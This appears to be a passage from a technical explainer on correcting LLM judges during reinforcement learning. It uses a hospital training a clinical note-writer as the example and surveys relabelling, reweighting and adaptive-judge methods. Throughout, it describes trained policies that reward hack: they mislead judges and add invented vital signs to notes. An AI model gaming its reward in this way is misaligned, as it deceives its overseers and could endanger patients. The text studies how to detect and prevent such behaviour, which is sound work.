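With e = 0.1, every difference between groups shrinks by a fifth, but their order stays the same. The hospital can estimate e by having two physicians independently review some of the same notes.

Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than random ones because the correction reproduces them. If a labeller accepts invented readings whenever they look plausible, the recalibrated judge will too, and buying more labels from that labeller won't help.

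Labels from a stronger model cost much less than labels from a physician, but the model's accuracy on ordinary outputs may not last as the policy changes. The three models on the panel in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* each scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with human graders, which is within the range of agreement between human graders on similar benchmarks. However, Liu and colleagues found that policies trained against reasoning judges could also mislead the stronger model that had supplied the labels. *Rubric Dropout* likewise warns that a reference judge's errors may change along with the policy.

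So if the hospital can afford only some physician reviews, it should save them for notes written after training. A stronger model can label many of the earlier notes, with physicians checking a sample.

### The acceptance check

High agreement with held-out labels is not enough to approve a recalibrated judge, as Liu and colleagues' rubrics showed. A rise in the judge's own score is no better evidence. In the clinical experiment, after 128 updates every recalibrated judge scored the model trained against it above the untrained model, but in all three runs with base-model labels, the reference model rated the trained model's notes below the untrained model's.

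The hospital can test the correction directly before it commits to the full training run:

1. Train a copy of the base model against the recalibrated judge.
2. Choose consultations that played no part in the correction or the training, and draw one note for each from the copy and one from the base model.
3. Have physicians score both notes for overall quality, in random order and without knowing which model wrote which.
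4. Approve the judge only if the copy's notes are at least as good as the base model's and contain no new kind of serious error.

Landesberg and Narayan propose auditing each new policy to check whether the judge's average is right. Comparing the policy with the base model extends this audit because it also checks whether training was worth doing at all. In the example with four notes, using the logistic fit instead of the uncorrected judge raised the physicians' average from 0.27 to 0.53, but the untrained model's average was 0.57. The physicians should rate overall quality because scoring with the edited rubric would hide whatever the rubric omits.

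The trial run can be too short. In the clinical experiment, the harm from base-model labels was not visible after 32 updates. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the judge, scores on the separate benchmark HealthBench peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. That judge would have passed a trial that stopped at step 200. If the hospital cannot run a trial as long as the real run, it should treat a pass as covering only the steps tested, and stop the real run there for another check.

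The number of reviews limits how small a difference in quality the check can detect. Suppose the difference in quality between two notes on the same consultation has a standard deviation of 0.25. The hospital would need about 128 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop of 0.062 that base-model labels led to after 64 updates. The drop was larger after 128 updates, so about 63 pairs would be enough. With envelope labels, quality ended 0.007 above the untrained model's, and confirming a gain that small would take about 10,000 pairs. The hospital can therefore afford enough reviews to reject a harmful correction, but not enough to show that a barely useful one is worth the cost of training.

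## Relabelling during training and reweighting old labels

The acceptance check covers only the steps that the trial run reached. To train beyond them, the hospital has to keep the judge accurate as the policy changes. It can buy labels on the policy's current outputs, or try reweighting the labels it already has.

Buying new labels is the older approach. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Anthropic with first using it in 2022. Anthropic's reward models were unreliable on high-scoring answers, which were rare in its data, so it collected new comparisons on its latest model's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Meta also collected comparisons partway through training for Llama 2 in 2023. Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *D2PO*, say that developers often choose the timing of such rounds ad hoc.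 Labelling notes from a judge-optimised copy, as in the clinical experiment, is one round of this approach.

Like labels on a judge-optimised model's outputs, these new labels rarely reveal outputs that the judge underrates. Once the policy's outputs have lost their variety, the physicians can no longer get the examples they need to correct those low scores.

### Four rounds of relabelling

Wolf and colleagues ran iterated RLHF for four rounds on everyday instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labellers. Each round had three steps:

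1. Draw two answers from the latest policy for each of 1,000 instructions, and have the large model choose the better one.
2. Train a new reward model on the comparisons.
3. Train the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

They varied three choices, mostly with eight random seeds per setting.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the reward model | The latest round's, all rounds pooled, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds | Pooling was best |
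| Which reward model trains the policy | The latest one, an ensemble of all so far, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The base model, the latest policy, or a blend of the last round's starting and final weights | The base model was most reliable |

With pooled comparisons and a fresh start from the base model, the gap between the reward and the large model's score narrowed in each round. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. In the first round, the large model's score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the base model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model used.

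Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons held up much better than the first round's, which were trained on 1,000 comparisons of base-model outputs, so the improvement must have come partly from which outputs the labels covered. Pooling did better still, but by the fourth round it used 4,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues did not test 4,000 comparisons of base-model outputs, so their results do not show how much of pooling's advantage came from having more labels.

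Restarting from the base model worked best because a policy that had exploited one reward model rarely recovered under the next. Policies that continued from the previous round drifted further each time and became less random, so they had less room to change. After they overoptimised a second time, their average score never rose above zero. Blending the weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. A restart discards whatever the policy learned from a faulty reward model and keeps only the labels. It also brings back outputs that the policy had stopped producing, so the physicians can label them again.

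With the larger reward models, which had 160 million parameters, ensembles came close to pooling by the fourth round, and blending also improved. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the simulated labeller was perfectly consistent, so a hospital's gains could level off after a different number of rounds.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on its original labels but give more weight to outputs that the policy now favours. If a labeller preferred answer a to answer b, and μ is the current policy, the pair's weight is

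w = [μ(a)/π(a)] × [μ(b)/π(b)].

The reward model r then minimises

−(average over labelled pairs of w·log σ(r(a) − r(b))).

This is the usual loss for training on comparisons, multiplied by a factor w so that the average over base-model pairs estimates the average over pairs that the current policy would write. The method is a form of importance weighting, which statisticians have long used to learn about one distribution from data drawn from another.

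The argument for reweighting assumes that no reward model of the chosen kind can match human preferences everywhere. Given unlimited labels on base-model outputs, ordinary training finds the reward model that best fits those outputs. A different reward model generally fits the current policy's outputs best, so the ordinary estimate is statistically inconsistent, and more base-model labels do not remove the error. If the reward model could represent the preferences exactly, weighted and unweighted training would both learn them given enough data, and the weights would be unnecessary.

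The demonstration used a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, which could fit a small region of the reward surface but not all of it. Ordinary training stalled, while training that refitted the reward model twice on reweighted labels came close to the best possible policy.

They then trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to answer short chat requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs and judged the trained models' answers. The table gives the share of answers that the reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

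| Task | Policy | Ordinary RLHF | Reward model retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and each of the other rows comes from a single seed. Retraining needed no new labels and increased the running time by about a fifth.

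Reweighting probably accounts for only a small part of these gains. Full weights vary wildly for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. As a result, a pair that had become a million times more likely counted for 0.2% more than an unchanged pair, and one that had become a million times less likely counted for 1.4% less. Reweighting therefore barely changed the data the reward model was trained on.

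The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each refit measures drift from the latest policy instead of the base model. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without retraining the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights or from retraining itself, which gives the reward model different random errors. The comparison did not include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would distinguish these explanations.

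### How much information the weights leave

Suppose the physicians have scored 1,000 base-model notes, of which 1% contain invented vital signs, and such notes now make up 90% of what the policy writes. Each of those 10 notes gets a weight of 0.90/0.01 = 90, and each of the other 990 gets 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an average of similar precision, is

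(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights) = 1,000²/81,010, or about 12.

With 200 labels, it would be about 2.5. If none of the labelled notes had this fault, reweighting them could not reveal it.

The problem is worse for comparisons. The current policy would write two notes with invented vital signs 81% of the time, but only one base-model pair in 10,000 is of this kind, so a set of 1,000 pairs has a 90% chance of containing none. In that case the effective sample size would be about 22, which looks better than 12 even though the set has no pairs of the kind the policy usually writes. The average weight reveals the problem, because it would be about 0.19 when it should be close to 1.

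Real notes differ in many ways at once, so their weights spread out even faster. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve, n scored outputs have an effective sample size of about n·exp(−2·KL), where KL is the policy's divergence from the base model. For n comparisons, the effective sample size is about n·exp(−4·KL).

| KL divergence | Effective size of 1,000 scores | Effective size of 1,000 comparisons |
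|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 607 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 368 | 135 |
| 1 | 135 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | about 1 |

In Ackermann and colleagues' language-model runs, the KL divergence reached the tens. Full weights would have made the reward model depend on a few pairs, so they had to be flattened somewhat. Their error bound also grows in proportion to the largest weight, which for a pair of outputs can be as large as the square of the coverage factor.

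Even with unlimited labels, reweighting can make a simple correction worse. In the earlier example with four notes, fitting a logistic curve to the judge-optimised model's outputs reversed the judge's ranking and favoured the worst of the three honest notes. Weighting base-model labels to match that model would produce the same curve. A correction that is accurate for the model's current outputs can be wrong for those it produces after more training, which is another reason to pool old and new labels.

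### Adapting the judge to unlabelled outputs

The current policy's outputs are free to generate even when labels for them are expensive. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL that uses these unlabelled outputs to adapt the reward model:

1. Train a reward model on the existing comparisons.
2. Train the policy against it for one pass through the prompts, then draw one new answer to each prompt.
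3. Train a second network, the critic, to distinguish the reward model's internal representations of the labelled answers from those of the new ones.
4. Adjust the reward model to make the two sets harder to distinguish while it continues to fit the labels.
5. Return to step 2.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. If the method works, good new answers end up near good old ones and receive similar scores.

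Wu and Choudhury tested this on 227 prompts that a model should either answer or refuse, some of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with three seeds. With DIAL, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The task suits the method because new answers still either comply or refuse, as the labelled ones did.

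Their theory bounds the error on new outputs by the error on old ones plus a multiple of the distance between them. This bound can hold only if outputs that lie close together deserve similar labels, an assumption missing from the theorem. Afrin and Shihab proved that unlabelled data cannot confirm this assumption. It could easily fail for the hospital, because a note with an invented blood pressure looks much like one with a real reading. DIAL also trains the reward model to ignore differences between old and new outputs, so if invention is the main difference, the adapted judge could become worse at detecting it.

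Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure, in which the reward model matches the wrong groups and learns a shortcut. They also found that labels help much more when the two sets differ a lot. When they moved a reward model from short fragments of student arguments to full essays, DIAL raised its rank correlation with human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, while training on labelled essays gave 0.855.

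### Judges that change along with the policy

Several methods from 2026 update the judge throughout training. What matters most is where the corrections come from. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), they come partly from automatic checks of whether the policy completed its task. The reward model gives three verdicts on each step of an attempt, each +1 or −1. The step's score is

R = (outcome, +1 or −1) + (average of the three verdicts),

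and each verdict S earns the reward model R × S. If the attempt succeeds and the verdicts are +1, +1 and −1, then R = 4/3, so the approvals earn 4/3 and the disapproval earns −4/3.

The average verdict lies between −1 and 1, so it can cancel the true outcome but never outweigh it. If all three verdicts approve a step in a failed attempt, R is zero and the reward model learns nothing from that step. The rule therefore fails to correct the reward model's most confident mistakes.

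Updating the reward model helped moderately. In a text-based game, updates raised the policy's success rate from 51.1% to 55.6% on familiar kinds of task and from 59.3% to 61.8% on new kinds. On computer-use tasks, the gains were 1.3 and 0.2 points. When Wang and colleagues gave the reward model's own verdicts more influence over its training, it agreed more often with a stronger model about individual steps but became slightly worse at predicting real outcomes.

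An automatic check provides a true label for every attempt at almost no cost. The hospital has no such check for a clinical note, and methods for open-ended writing often rely on another model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model reads the answers that training is reinforcing, looks for signs of reward hacking and writes new penalties for a judge to apply. *HarnessRL* (2026) uses separate model calls to propose and approve each change to a rubric. A rise in reward cannot validate a new rubric, so the approval step rescores recorded answers. A change that targets a spurious criterion must lower those answers' scores.

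These methods can respond to a new exploit within a few steps, much faster than physicians could. But if the model that proposes rules rates an invented reading as plausible, it will not write a penalty for it. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator and that developers still need preference data from outside the system. It also warns that a judge and a policy that adapt together may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. The hospital could use a model to propose new rules during training, but physicians would still have to check whether the resulting notes are better.

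### When to relabel

The simplest schedule is to relabel after a fixed number of steps. This is easy to plan around physicians' availability, but the right interval depends on how quickly the policy learns to exploit the judge. In the clinical experiment, the harm from base-model labels appeared between updates 32 and 64, so relabelling every 60 updates would have been too late to catch most of the deterioration as it happened.

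Ackermann and colleagues compared fixed intervals for refitting the judge, although they retrained it on old labels. Refitting after every 100,000 training samples worked better than refitting after every 50,000 or 25,000. They suspect this is because a helper network that predicts future reward needs time to recover after each reset. If so, the result doesn't help much in deciding how often to buy labels, but it suggests that changing the judge often can disrupt training.

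A second option is to relabel when the policy's KL divergence from the base model reaches a threshold. The training program can calculate the divergence at every step without labels. The threshold is hard to choose because the divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is harmful. In the clinical experiment, severe fabrications rose from 1.6% to 15.1% of notes. That rise requires a divergence of only 0.21, whereas a harmless change of style could produce a much larger one. A rough threshold is the divergence at which notes began to get worse in a trial run on the same task.

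The third option is to label a small sample of current outputs at intervals and buy a full batch of labels only if the sample reveals a problem. The hospital could use the mean-residual test or the quantities it already logs during training, but for a rare, serious fault a simple count may be enough. For example, it could review 20 notes and relabel if at least two contain severe fabrications. This rule would trigger relabelling 83% of the time if the rate of severe fabrications were 15.1%, and about 4% of the time at the untrained model's rate of 1.6%.

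Ten such checks would use up a budget of 200 reviews, with about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. The hospital can save reviews by using the KL divergence to decide when to check, and by having a stronger model read the notes at intermediate points. If the notes pass, their reviews can still be added to the pool for the next correction.

None of these studies compares the three options directly. Only a labelled check measures the judge's errors, so it is the best basis for deciding whether to buy more labels.

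### One round or several

Several rounds of labelling are most useful when correcting one error reveals another. The earlier example has one good output and four rare bad ones, which the judge scores 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Suppose the hospital trains to the ideal policy at an optimisation pressure of β = 2 (a KL penalty with a weight of 0.5), labels that policy's outputs until it finds the most common bad one, corrects the judge's score for it, and starts again from the base model.

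| Round | Share of bad outputs before labelling | Average labels to find the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 1 |
| 3 | 52% | 2 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 21 |

Four rounds find all the errors with about 25 labels. Finding them in one round would take about 445,000 labels from the judge-optimised model, or 10 from a source that drew all five outputs equally often. Each extra round requires another training run, but it replaces the reweighting, which nobody can yet do well for long texts. The hospital also has to keep its earlier corrections, because the first bad output would come back if it used only the latest labels.

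Extra rounds save little when the judge overrates all four outputs equally, because a single round finds them in about eight draws. A single round is also enough if one label leads to a rule that covers all the errors. Zhao and colleagues' two-round guarantee falls between these cases. It needs only one batch from an interim policy, but it assumes that the first batch has already made the reward model fairly accurate everywhere.

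Singhal and colleagues compared collecting all labels before training with collecting some during it, keeping the total number equal. They used four artificial tasks with known scores and between 2,600 and 5,600 comparisons per run. Methods that used 1,600 comparisons before training and spread the rest over the run did much better than methods that used them all before training. In one task, the policy had to fit as many of 30 common words as possible into a short text. With a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons, it scored 7.8. When trained directly on 1,600 comparisons at the start and 4,000 more collected during the run, it scored 16.2. D2PO, which also kept updating a reward model, scored higher still.

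The fixed reward models failed because they became less accurate on the policy's current outputs. On two tasks their accuracy fell at times to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the updated models stayed above that level. In a more realistic chat experiment, GPT-4 labelled 500 comparisons in five batches and again gave D2PO higher scores than the alternatives. But on a separate chat benchmark, neither approach was consistently better.

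Two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit of relabelling. First, the new comparisons trained the policy directly as well as the reward model. Second, on some tasks the initial comparisons came from a public dataset rather than the policy's own outputs, so the early labels were a poor match for the policy from the start. The schedule would also be impractical for physicians. In the word task, Singhal and colleagues collected two labels at a time on 2,000 occasions.

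They compare many small batches of labels with one batch collected before training. Neither they nor Wolf and colleagues test using all the labels on a single batch of outputs from a judge-optimised model. To test this, the hospital could use 200 reviews on notes from one judge-optimised copy in one arm, and 50 reviews after each of four training runs in the other. Physicians would then compare the final models' notes.
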